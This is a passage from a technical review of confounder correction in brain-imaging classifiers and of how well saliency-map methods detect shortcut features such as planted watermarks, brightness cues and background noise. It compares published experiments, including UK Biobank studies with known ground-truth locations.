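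A measure of effect size would be steadier. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of a whole layer's variance that a nuisance explains, given the true outcome and any other measured variables. That share doesn't systematically grow with the number of people. But in the example with 400 features, it would be 0.25%, which looks negligible even though the layer explains half the variance in age.

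### Holding the score fixed

The regression holds s constant, but the network computes s from the features being tested. Holding s constant can therefore create an association between a feature and age, or hide one. Let d again be a disease feature unrelated to age, and let g be age plus some noise. The table shows the test's results for three networks that combine d and g differently, given a sample large enough to detect any real association.

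| The network's score | Disease feature d | Age feature g | Masked map |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = d | Kept | Removed | Disease regions, as before masking |
| s = d + g | Removed | Removed | Blank |
| s = g | Kept | Kept | Age regions, as before masking |

In the middle row, if two people have the same score, the older one probably has a higher g, so their d must be lower to give the same total. Among people with the same score, d therefore varies with age, although it doesn't in the population. Statisticians call this collider bias.

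The bottom row is worse because this network relies on age alone. Since g and s are identical, s explains g completely, so β2 is zero and the feature passes. Spreading the shortcut across many features doesn't help either. If the score is the average of a hundred features, each equal to age plus its own noise, then each feature equals the score plus a remainder unrelated to either age or the score. The expected β2 is zero for all hundred, so the supposedly confounder-free map shows the effects of ageing almost undiminished.

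These calculations assume that the score is a plain sum, but Zhao and colleagues use a score squeezed between 0 and 1, which partly helps their method. A network that fits its training data closely gives nearly all patients a score near 1 and nearly all controls a score near 0. Holding the score fixed is then almost the same as holding the diagnosis fixed, which correctly keeps d and removes g in the middle row. That may be why the experiment with the blobs came out so well, since the four widths together nearly determine the group. But it's odd for the quality of a correction to depend on how closely the network has fitted its training data, when the investigators know the diagnosis and could have used it directly.

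### A deliberately strict test

Zhao and colleagues defend the test as conservative. It may discard some real group differences, but it is sensitive to confounding, and researchers can change the p-value threshold to adjust this balance. They chose a simple regression over a mediation model, a common tool for analysing confounding, because it makes fewer assumptions and detects more. Adeli and colleagues defend the threshold more explicitly. They left out the usual correction for running many tests because they wanted to catch as many confounded features as possible.

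For someone about to announce that a brain region differs between two groups, it is better to remove too many features than too few. If a few strong features contain the nuisance, losing some clean ones is acceptable. But if the nuisance is spread thinly, catching 95% of the 400 weak features with 345 people requires a threshold of about p < 0.92, which would also remove 92% of the clean features. And no threshold reliably catches a feature whose expected β2 is zero, like those in the network that only estimates age.

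### From masking features to correcting them

The group's next method, CF-Net, moved the correction into training. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues attached a second predictor to the features and gave it the job of predicting age. The encoder learns to minimise

classification loss + λ · corr²(age, predicted age)

while the age predictor tries to make the correlation as large as possible. λ sets how much the encoder cares about hiding age. The age predictor trains only on healthy controls. Because they all have the same diagnosis, the encoder isn't under pressure to discard signs of HIV merely because the patients are older.

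Unlike masking, this changes the predictions, so we can check whether they improve. On 122 patients and 122 controls of similar ages, CF-Net was 74.2% accurate and an ordinary network 68.4%. The ordinary network correctly classified only 36% of the younger patients in this group, and CF-Net 63%. A new age predictor trained on CF-Net's features reached a correlation of just 0.12. The ordinary network's map highlighted areas near the ventricles and the cerebellum. In CF-Net's map, saliency was higher in the precentral and postcentral gyri, which earlier studies had linked to HIV.

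On the adolescent scans, CF-Net's map highlighted only subcortical regions, whereas the masked map from 2019 had highlighted mainly the temporal lobe. The maps come from separately trained networks and need not agree, but both were supposed to show sex differences in the same 674 brains without the effects of puberty.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Metadata Normalization*, went back to regression but stopped throwing features away. During training, a special layer fits

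f_j = β_z·z + β_y·y + remainder

and passes on f_j − β_z·z. The true label y has replaced the score s, which avoids the problems in the table. Subtraction also deals with the other difficulties in the linear case. Each of the 400 weak features loses its small trace of age, so no weighted sum of them can recover it. Rotating the features rotates the coefficients in the same way, so the choice of axes no longer matters. Concept erasure, which developed mostly around language models, relies on similar linear algebra.

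The coefficients have proved hard to estimate. Metadata Normalization estimates them from small batches of training data, and *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (2022) replaced this calculation with an extra penalty during training. Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, compared these methods on sex classification from 10,686 children's scans, with puberty as the confounder. They measured dependence with squared distance correlation, which is zero only if the features and the confounder are independent. For girls, it rose from 0.022 in the uncorrected network to 0.062 with Metadata Normalization, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the batch size. Their own version updates the coefficients as each new example arrives. It reduced the correlation to 0.009,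 while accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.1%. The cerebellum also dropped out of the ten most relevant regions, although it had remained after the masking in the study by Adeli and colleagues.

There are also doubts about the goal itself. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that making predictions uncorrelated with a nuisance variable doesn't generally remove its influence. They assume that the outcome is the sum of an effect of the image, f_X(X), and a direct effect of the nuisance, f_Z(Z), plus noise. A network that sees only the image learns

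f_X(X) + E[f_Z(Z) | X]

where the second term is the best guess, from the image, at the effect of the nuisance. One of their examples is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is related to sex for social reasons, so the network gives a higher score to any brain that looks male.

Subtracting the men's average score from every man's score, and the women's average from every woman's, removes the correlation between score and sex. But men with more typically male brains still score higher than other men, for reasons unrelated to drinking. Requiring the scores to be uncorrelated with sex during training doesn't generally give the right answer either if the nuisance variable also affects the outcome through the image.

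Pfeuffer and colleagues instead refit the network's last layer with the nuisance variable as an extra term, so that the image features don't have to serve as a proxy for it. On brain scans with deliberately induced confounding, this brought performance close to that of a network trained on unconfounded data. Their proofs don't directly cover CF-Net or the label-adjusted form of Metadata Normalization, which remove the features' association with the nuisance variable only among people with the same diagnosis.

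## Image experiments with a planted nuisance

Nobody knows how much the classifier of HIV scans relied on age, so its saliency maps can't be checked against the truth. With photographs, researchers can plant a nuisance, such as a watermark that appears mostly on one class, and train a network on the images. They then test the network on images where the watermark is no longer correlated with the class. If performance drops, the network was using the watermark, and they can check whether its saliency maps show this.

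A network may not use a planted cue, even one that predicts the class perfectly, because the object in the picture may predict the class just as well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in a 2020 benchmark from Julius Adebayo's group. The group gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. But a network trained on those images could classify them from the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might also have been correct.

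Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and altered only the images labeled positive. The alteration was a blur, a change of brightness or hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Because the birds were now unrelated to the labels, a network could predict the labels only from the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct saliency map for these networks should place nearly all of its attribution inside the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP came closest, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image.

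Each alteration had to stay within part of the image. If the whole image changes, all of a map's attribution falls inside the altered region, even if the map is random numbers. Scoring maps by location therefore can't test how well they handle a nuisance that is spread across the whole input.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

Another approach is to compare the maps of networks that have learned different things about the same nuisance. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, did this to re-examine a well-known success of LRP. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. The demonstration had no control network without a reason to use the watermark, but many people concluded from it that LRP reveals what a network has learned.

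Clark and colleagues made three datasets from 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs, adding a translucent white watermark to some of the images in two of them. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the class. The third set had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each set and tested every network on all three.

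They then made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between a baseline and the input, much as Integrated Gradients does. Deconvolution passes a signal backwards through the network and discards negative values. For each map, the researchers divided the average absolute attribution of pixels in the watermark area by the average over the whole image. This ratio, called relative importance, is 1 when the two averages are equal.

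The table shows the networks' performance and the relative importance from Integrated Gradients on photographs of cats. AUROC is the percentage chance that the network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so random guessing would give 50.

| Training images | AUROC, confounded test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, no watermarks | Importance with watermark | Importance without |
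|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 2.44 | 1.17 |

The confounded network loses 13 points when the watermark stops predicting the class, so it was clearly using the watermark. The balanced network performs about equally well in all conditions. Yet their saliency maps are nearly alike. The watermark covers 12% of the image and receives about 23% of the attribution in the confounded network and 21% in the balanced one.

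Across all three settings, the presence of the watermark in the test image explains between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variance in relative importance. The type of training data, confounded or balanced, explains 2 to 3%. The difference between networks trained on the two types is small but statistically reliable, and it goes in the expected direction for every method. It is largest for LRP-αβ, at 2.11 against 1.77 on cats. But someone with one network and one map would have nothing to compare the map with. Varying the watermark's position between images gave similar results.

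When the watermark always appears in the same place, its absence is as informative as its presence, so a network that relies on it should also depend on that area in unmarked images. But the area's relative importance stayed between 1.0 and 1.2 on those images. Zhou and colleagues had also found that maps often detect a watermark's presence better than its absence. They suggest that a network may respond only to the watermark's presence and otherwise predict the other class, which would leave the map nothing specific to highlight in an unmarked image.

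The highest scores come from networks trained on images without watermarks. Their AUROC drops from 89.8 to 87.1 when watermarks appear at random, and to 84.7 when most of the dogs have one, so the watermark evidently disturbs their predictions. On average, it seems to push them towards "cat". These networks never learned a shortcut, but they do use the watermark at test time, as this account defines "used", so their high scores don't necessarily mean that their maps are wrong. The balanced network is the better control, because watermarks barely affect its performance.

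### Brightness across the whole image

In the same study, Clark and colleagues also tested brightness, a nuisance with no location in the image. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and recoded each from red, green and blue into hue, lightness and saturation, which gave brightness its own input channel, spread over all the pixels. In the confounded setting, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. All other images, including the whole baseline set, had a standard distribution of lightness.

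Networks trained on the confounded images reached an AUROC of 96.8 on images of the same kind, 87.0 on baseline images, and 64.3 on balanced ones, where some animals are bright and some vehicles dark. Networks trained on the balanced images stayed between 89.1 and 89.6 on all three. The confounded networks therefore clearly relied on brightness, and their AUROC fell more than twice as much as in the watermark study. The two falls aren't a fair comparison of global and local cues, because a darkened or brightened image always revealed the class in the confounded data, whereas one watermark in five was on a cat image.

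Clark and colleagues computed the lightness channel's attribution in the maps relative to the average of the three channels. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright images than in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. The distributions looked much the same for confounded, balanced and baseline networks. The gap in relative attribution between bright and dark images was somewhat wider for the confounded networks, particularly with LRP-αβ, but the researchers did not calculate shares of variance as they did for the watermark.

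Deconvolution was the exception. In the balanced and baseline networks, its lightness score didn't depend on the image's brightness. In the confounded networks, the score was slightly higher for both darkened and brightened images than for standard ones. A good method should show this pattern, because both alterations reveal the class. But in the watermark study, Deconvolution separated confounded from balanced networks no better than the other methods did.

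### Visible structure or large numbers?

Clark and colleagues argue that these methods, like an edge detector, highlight the watermark because its sharp edges and bright pixels make it visually salient. For comparison, they applied a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and does not use a network. The filter gave the watermark on cats a relative importance of 1.79, between the values that Integrated Gradients gave for the balanced and confounded networks.

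To separate edges from brightness, the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that 1 meant darkest and 0 brightest. The pictures looked the same and the edge detector's output didn't change. Newly trained networks performed as before, falling from 92.2 to 78.2 in the confounded setting. But Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't, even in the networks that relied on it. In the networks that had never seen a watermark, Integrated Gradients showed no clear change. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was there. The researchers infer that raw pixel values matter more than edges for most of the methods.

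The formulas help explain this reversal. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, a white pixel can receive a large score if it is coded as 1 but receives none if it is coded as 0. LRP-ε is close to input times gradient and has the same weakness. The three methods therefore respond to large pixel values, and "salience" is a slightly misleading name for this because the watermark is equally visible under both codings. A different baseline might change the result, and the study didn't include the plain gradient map, which doesn't multiply by the input.

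The experiments by Zhou and colleagues also only partly support the salience explanation. For networks that had to rely on an image alteration, they varied its visibility, for example by changing the watermark's font size. If visibility were the main cause, attribution should have risen with it, but it did so consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. Part of the reason may be that their images were coded differently, with zero near the average colour instead of at black.

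The 2026 study used default settings for the attribution methods, as did the 2019 demonstration. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) instead tuned every method's settings on a validation set before comparing them, so a defender of these methods could object to the use of defaults. Clark and colleagues reply that tuning a method to find the right structures requires knowing where they are, and people who use maps in practice usually don't. A more serious limitation is that the 2026 study tested only small convolutional networks with three rounds of convolution.

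### Is the total attribution a fair test?

Integrated Gradients and LRP give each pixel a signed score for a particular class, so a pixel can count for or against "dog". Clark and colleagues took the absolute values of these scores before adding them up because they wanted a measure of importance that wasn't specific to a class. Taking absolute values can hide the difference they were looking for.

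Suppose a watermark brightens two black pixels from 0 to 1. In one linear model, both pixels have a weight of +3 for "dog", so the watermark raises the dog score by 6. In another, the weights are +3 and −3, so the watermark has no effect on the score. Input times gradient gives the pair a total absolute attribution of 6 in both models, but the signed totals are 6 and 0. Training on balanced data should favor weights like those in the second model, because the network has to respond to the animal behind the watermark without letting the watermark affect the score.

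For a method with the completeness property, the point holds exactly. Write A_v(x) for the attribution of pixel v in image x, and let x⁺ be the same image with the watermark added or the brightness raised. As the attributions in each map add up to the score minus the baseline's score, and the baseline is the same for both images,

Σ_v A_v(x⁺) − Σ_v A_v(x) = s(x⁺) − s(x)

The signed total therefore changes by exactly as much as the network's output, however widely the nuisance is spread. Taking absolute values before summing breaks this equality. So the 2026 study does not show that these attributions lack information about what the network uses.

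The equation is a weak defence of saliency maps, because anyone can compute the right-hand side without a map by running the network on both images and subtracting the outputs. Completeness also doesn't determine where the attributions change, so adding a watermark may alter the scores of pixels on the dog.

Another problem with the lightness measure is that the lightness channel contains the animal's outlines and shading as well as the photograph's overall brightness. A network that ignores overall brightness still needs this channel to recognise a horse. In the four-voxel example from the beginning, the absolute values of the derivatives summed to 4 for the network that did not respond to brightness and to 1 for the one that did. So the channel's share of absolute attribution could easily be the same in a confounded and a balanced network, or higher in the balanced one, even if the gradients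 are correct.

The study does fairly test the usual way of reading a heat map, in which people notice a bright watermark and infer that the network relies on it. They would have noticed the watermark in the balanced network's map as well. The results seriously undermine that inference, and no property of the signed totals changes this.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether saliency maps help someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Their example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They planted a tag, stripes or a background blur in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on the planted cue, they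 added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classified the network as using a shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. For a clean network, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

They compared maps with SSIM, an index of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the range of scores on hand X-rays for the gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

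| Measure | What it compares | Tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | Shortcut network's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | Shortcut and clean networks' maps of an unmarked image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.24–0.29 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | Shortcut and clean networks' maps of a marked image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.47–0.49 |

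The maps highlighted the tag when it was there but did much worse with the blur. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, scored best on the known tag, at 0.81. It also had the worst false-alarm score, at 0.68, and its maps of unmarked images hardly distinguished shortcut networks from clean ones.

The 2026 results show similar false alarms. On the dog photographs, gradient maps from clean networks had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal tag-only map, compared with 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag. Someone using these scores to decide which networks depended on the tag would therefore have chosen the clean ones.

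The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. But scores of 0.35 to 0.39 indicate weak similarity by their own rule, so the maps from the shortcut and clean networks looked quite different on unmarked images. Two clean networks with different random starting points might differ just as much. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the shortcut rather than retraining.

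Their experiment with 200 people avoids this difficulty because it measures decisions. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Each rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and the researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. For shortcut networks, people who saw only the predictions gave a median rating of 4. People who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not they had received the warning. The only group to reject the network, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive the output is to a concept that the investigator chooses in advance.

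The background blur is the closest this study comes to a distributed nuisance, but the resemblance is weak. The blur leaves the animal or hand sharp, and the researchers describe all three cues as spatially localised, which let them draw an ideal map. The low scores for blur show that maps have trouble with a large, inconspicuous region, but the study didn't test a nuisance that affects every pixel.

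### Training a classifier to recognise the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first tested the 2022 measures on artificial maps. Ideal maps, which highlighted the cue exactly when they should, scored 1.000 for the known signal and about 0.99 on the other two measures. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996 on the same measures. Because noise and ideal maps score almost the same, the scores alone provide little evidence about whether a method works.

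Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from a saliency map whether the network that produced it relied on a given cue. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 60. Its test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is chance. Noise maps scored 0.51.

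The networks classified simple shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe, or faint noise added to every pixel, and only the noise is a fully global nuisance. The table shows the results for Integrated Gradients.

| Images | Square | Stripe | Noise on every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Rendered 3D scenes (3dshapes) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

So the maps do contain information about reliance on a global nuisance, though for the flat shapes they contain less than they do about reliance on the local cues. In the 3D scenes, the classifier was almost always right even when the image didn't contain the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

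This conflicts less with the 2026 study than it may seem. Clark and colleagues reduced each map to one number, and the network's training had little effect on that number. A classifier given every pixel of a map can detect faint patterns that a single number doesn't capture. It tests what information can be decoded from the maps, as a probe does for internal features.

The nuisance is "unknown" only in the sense that the classifier isn't given its location in the image. The classifier still needs dozens of example networks with exactly this shortcut, and building those requires already knowing what the nuisance is. The score might also reflect something other than reliance. If the clean networks were trained on fewer images containing the cue, for instance, the classifier could be responding to novelty. In the watermark study, the difference between networks trained without watermarks and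 balanced ones explained 10 to 33% of the variance in relative importance, compared with 2 to 3% for confounding.

### Backgrounds that act as suppressors

All these experiments include a planted cue that helps to predict the class in at least one setting. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) used correlated background noise as a nuisance that is useful only as a suppressor. Each 64 × 64 image contains a T, an L or both, each made of four blocks, and the location of these shapes is the ground truth. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing correlates the noise in nearby pixels, so a network can subtract a pixel just outside a shape from one inside it to make the shape clearer.

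The benchmark tests sixteen attribution methods on four problems. In the simplest, one class has a T in one corner and the other has an L in a different corner. Another multiplies the shape and the background. In a third, the shape can appear anywhere, rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees. In the last, both shapes are always present and the class depends on whether their signs match, so neither shape alone predicts the class.

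With smoothed backgrounds, most methods placed more of their importance outside the shapes, most clearly when the shape could move. The Laplace filter located the shapes better than nearly all the attribution methods on smoothed backgrounds, both in that problem and in the one with two shapes. Networks with similar accuracy could have very different maps. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem and best of all with two fixed shapes, but worse when the shape moved, because they tend to reproduce the complete pattern from the training data.

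The comparison between backgrounds isn't perfectly controlled, because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the shapes separately for each background to keep the networks above 80% accuracy. In the moving-shape problem, the shape's weight in the mixture was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise, so the fainter shape could explain some of the drop in map quality. The two-shape problem is a cleaner test of the background because it used a weight of 0.1 for both backgrounds. The edge filter's success is less surprising on smoothed noise, where the shapes have almost the only sharp edges in the image.

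As with the linear benchmarks, the scoring counts any importance outside the shape as an error, so it can't distinguish a map that is unfaithful to the network from a faithful map of a network that uses suppressors.

### Local and global nuisances

Networks learn global shortcuts readily. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) planted a local and a global shortcut in small photographs from CIFAR-10. The local cue was a line of three pixels in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The global cue was a faint mask of fixed noise over the whole image, different for each class and hardly visible to people. Each cue appeared in 30% of the training images. Accuracy was low for both cues when the researchers put them on the wrong classes at test time.

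They computed no saliency maps and instead detected the cues by training a network with a single convolutional layer on the same images. This network was too simple to learn much besides the shortcuts, so the images it classified most confidently were mostly those with a planted cue. A rule based on its confidence identified which images contained the cue with 91.5% accuracy for the local cue and 90.4% for the global one, compared with 70% for calling every image clean. Whether the cue was local or global made almost no difference because the method doesn't depend on where in the image the cue is.

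Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, also test for a dependency without locating it in the image. They planted one in a smiling classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to its output. Then they altered a photograph of a face until the smiling score fell, using a second network to keep the face realistic, and measured the change in the eyebrow classifier's output relative to the change in the smiling score. In their example, the ratio was 0.01 for the original smiling classifier and 0.97 for the modified one. Eyebrows are a local feature, but the calculation would work just as well for a nuisance that affects the whole image, given a classifier for it.

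When the nuisance is a local cue, a saliency map can be right or wrong about its location. Maps often highlight a visible tag or watermark, but they also highlight the tag in networks that don't rely on it. A global cue has no single location to check, and the available measures are a channel's share of the attribution, which mixes brightness with shape, or a classifier trained on maps from many networks. The lightness study shows that a network can depend heavily on a global nuisance while an ordinary summary of its maps looks almost normal. The study doesn't rule out a trace of the nuisance in the maps, and the results with noise on every pixel suggest there is one.

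These experiments are easier to interpret than studies of age or head size because an experimenter can add a watermark to a photograph without changing the cat. Nobody can make a brain twenty years older and change nothing else, so matched pairs of scans don't exist. Every brain scan shows some degree of ageing, so there is no equivalent of an unmarked image. The performance test is also weaker, because if a classifier does worse on a sample in which patients and controls have the same age, that sample may also differ in other ways, such as the severity of the disease.

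Natural nuisances also affect the same tissue as the disease. The watermark and the cat are separate even where they overlap, and the computer that combined them has a record of both. But when age and HIV have both enlarged a ventricle, there is no record of how much each contributed.

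## Brain scans in which the signal's location is known

Without altering the scans, researchers can know where a saliency map should be bright if they train the network to predict something that depends on a single brain structure. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, did this with scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. For each target, they trained a 3D version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

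### A target that depends on one structure

Saliency maps are hard to check when the target is the volume of the hippocampus, even though it seems a natural choice. People with large heads tend to have large hippocampi, and the hippocampus shrinks with age along with much of the brain, so a network could estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles. If the map then highlighted the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the map was wrong or the network had used them.

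Siegel and colleagues therefore removed the shared part from the target. UK Biobank supplies hundreds of measures for each brain, such as the volume or thickness of individual structures. To correct the volume of the left hippocampus, they took 99 measures of structures beneath the cortex and dropped every measure of either hippocampus. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the measures that capture most of their shared variation. Finally, they regressed the raw volume t on the first K components, p_1 to p_K, and kept the remainder:

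t_corrected = t − (β0 + β1·p_1 + … + βK·p_K)

This resembles the remedy for linear models, which subtracts the part of the target that the nuisance variable predicts. Here the components are used in place of the nuisance variable, and the subtraction happens before training.

They chose K by eye, looking for the value that best confined correlations between voxels and the corrected measure to the structure. K ranged from 15 to 55 components for volumes and from 145 to 425 for cortical surface areas. Of the voxels that correlated significantly with the intensity of the right pallidum, a small structure deep in the brain, 15% were in or near it before the correction and all were afterwards. The correction worked less well for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a fold of cortex, raising the share from 7% to 52%.

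To check that the signal was local, the researchers set the structure and a margin around it to zero in every scan and trained new networks on what was left. R² fell from 0.74 to 0.00 for the pallidum, from 0.72 to 0.04 for the hippocampus and from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate. For the brain stem it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so the brain stem's corrected volume was still partly predictable from the remaining image.

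### How the methods scored

Siegel and colleagues scored the maps in three ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total absolute score that falls inside the structure:

(sum of |scores| inside the structure) / (sum of |scores| in the whole map)

The true positive rate is the share of maps in which the right structure is in the top three of about a hundred brain regions, ranked by the 99th percentile of the scores in each. The false positive rate is the share of cases in which a score more than 2 cm from the structure exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of it.

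The table gives the true and false positive rates for eight corrected measures. For LRP, it shows the lowest and highest rates among four common sets of propagation rules.

| Corrected measure | True positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM | False positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.11–0.45 |
| Putamen, intensity | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.26–0.48 |
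| Caudate, volume | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41–0.72 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.63–0.86 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08–0.22 |

SmoothGrad almost always found the right structure and had consistently high relevance mass accuracy. Grad-CAM often missed the structure completely. Taking its map from an earlier layer with a finer grid raised its true positive rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65, but lowered it for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08. LRP tended to highlight large areas far from the target. These results matter for the existing literature because Grad-CAM and LRP are the methods brain-imaging studies use most.

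The next two stages spread the signal over several places. In the second, the researchers invented two diseases. "Patients" with the first had a large gyrus rectus and a small caudate, and those with the second had a thick postcentral gyrus and a small hippocampus. The networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly, only slightly better than the 75% they would have reached by calling everyone healthy. In the third stage, the network predicted the volume of white-matter lesions, bright spots that become more common with age, with an R² of 0.93. Each person's lesions served as the ground truth. SmoothGrad did well on both tasks, although its maps of each person's lesions were less sharp than its maps of single structures.

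The fourth target was age itself. No one knows exactly which regions a network should use to predict age, so Siegel and colleagues compared the 17 highest-ranked regions in each map with 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. The overlap was high for SmoothGrad. They present this comparison only as a plausibility check.

The main results also held for a second architecture, DenseNet-121. This is the strongest evidence so far that gradient maps can locate a signal in real brain scans.

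### The ranking reverses on photographs

LRP and Grad-CAM became popular because they work well on photographs. Siegel and colleagues tested this by applying the same methods to a 2D ResNet-50 and 7,769 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with object outlines as ground truth. LRP and Grad-CAM now had high relevance mass accuracy, and SmoothGrad did worse.

Their explanation is that developers tuned these methods to photographs. Grad-CAM's coarse, late-layer grid suits large objects made of simpler parts, but a white-matter lesion may be a few unusually bright voxels. The common LRP rules produce clean outlines of objects, and in brains they seem to favour sharp boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles. This fits the suggestion from the watermark experiments that some methods highlight whatever is visually salient. The most basic LRP rule, equivalent to input times gradient,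 did well on brains, so the problem is probably the tuned rules rather than the idea of passing relevance backwards.

However, the photograph and brain tests differ in more than the type of image. The photograph network chose between classes, while most of the brain networks predicted a quantity. The researchers discarded negative scores for photographs but used absolute values for brains. This matters because Grad-CAM and some LRP rules suppress negative contributions, which may be harmless when locating a dog but not when low intensity in the putamen should lower the prediction. The object outlines are also only an approximate ground truth, since a network may recognise a boat partly by the water.

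### Two accounts of the same ventricles

The methods also gave conflicting results in a case where the right answer is unknown. Siegel and colleagues trained two networks to predict age and computed maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and for matched controls. Such networks often overestimate the age of people with brain diseases, and multiple sclerosis enlarges the ventricles. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation assigned the ventricles a larger contribution to the predicted age in patients than in controls, while SmoothGrad, input times gradient and DeepLift assigned them a smaller one. (DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, here an average brain.) The results conflicted in the same way for the second network, which was trained from a different random starting point.

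On the first account, the network mistakes signs of the disease for signs of ageing, while on the second it has learned to discount them. Siegel and colleagues conclude that both can't be true, but that may not follow. If the predicted age levels off once the ventricles are very wide, the ventricles can contribute a great deal to the prediction while the gradient there is close to zero. That wouldn't easily explain DeepLift's result, though, because DeepLift measures the difference from a reference and its designers intended it to handle levelling off.

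The way the researchers processed the maps may also contribute. They scaled each map to its own 99th percentile, so the ventricles can look dimmer in patients because something else, such as their lesions, is brighter. They also kept only positive scores. In a gradient map, a positive score means that brightening the voxel would raise the predicted age. Fluid is dark in the type of scan they used, so a network that uses wide ventricles as a sign of age should have negative gradients at their edges. Using absolute values gave similar patterns, so discarding negative scores can't be the whole explanation. SmoothGrad's record on the corrected measures is a reason to trust it more than LRP here, but it doesn't establish what these networks do with an enlarged ventricle.

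### A distributed signal is not a distributed confounder

The correction that made the ground truth possible also removed most of the confounding. Siegel and colleagues name head size, age-related shrinkage and scanner effects as reasons regional measures correlate across the brain. They relied on the principal components to capture such influences and didn't regress the targets on head size, age or sex directly.

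It is less clear whether the inputs to those components included a measure of head size. UK Biobank lists a measure relative to estimated intracranial volume among the results of the software that produced the 99 subcortical measures, so that set may well have included one. The cortical set had 444 measures, exactly three for each of the atlas's 148 regions, so it had no separate measure of head size. The components would still have captured much of head size, because larger heads have more cortex in nearly every region. The scans had also been linearly aligned to a standard brain, which usually rescales heads to a similar size.

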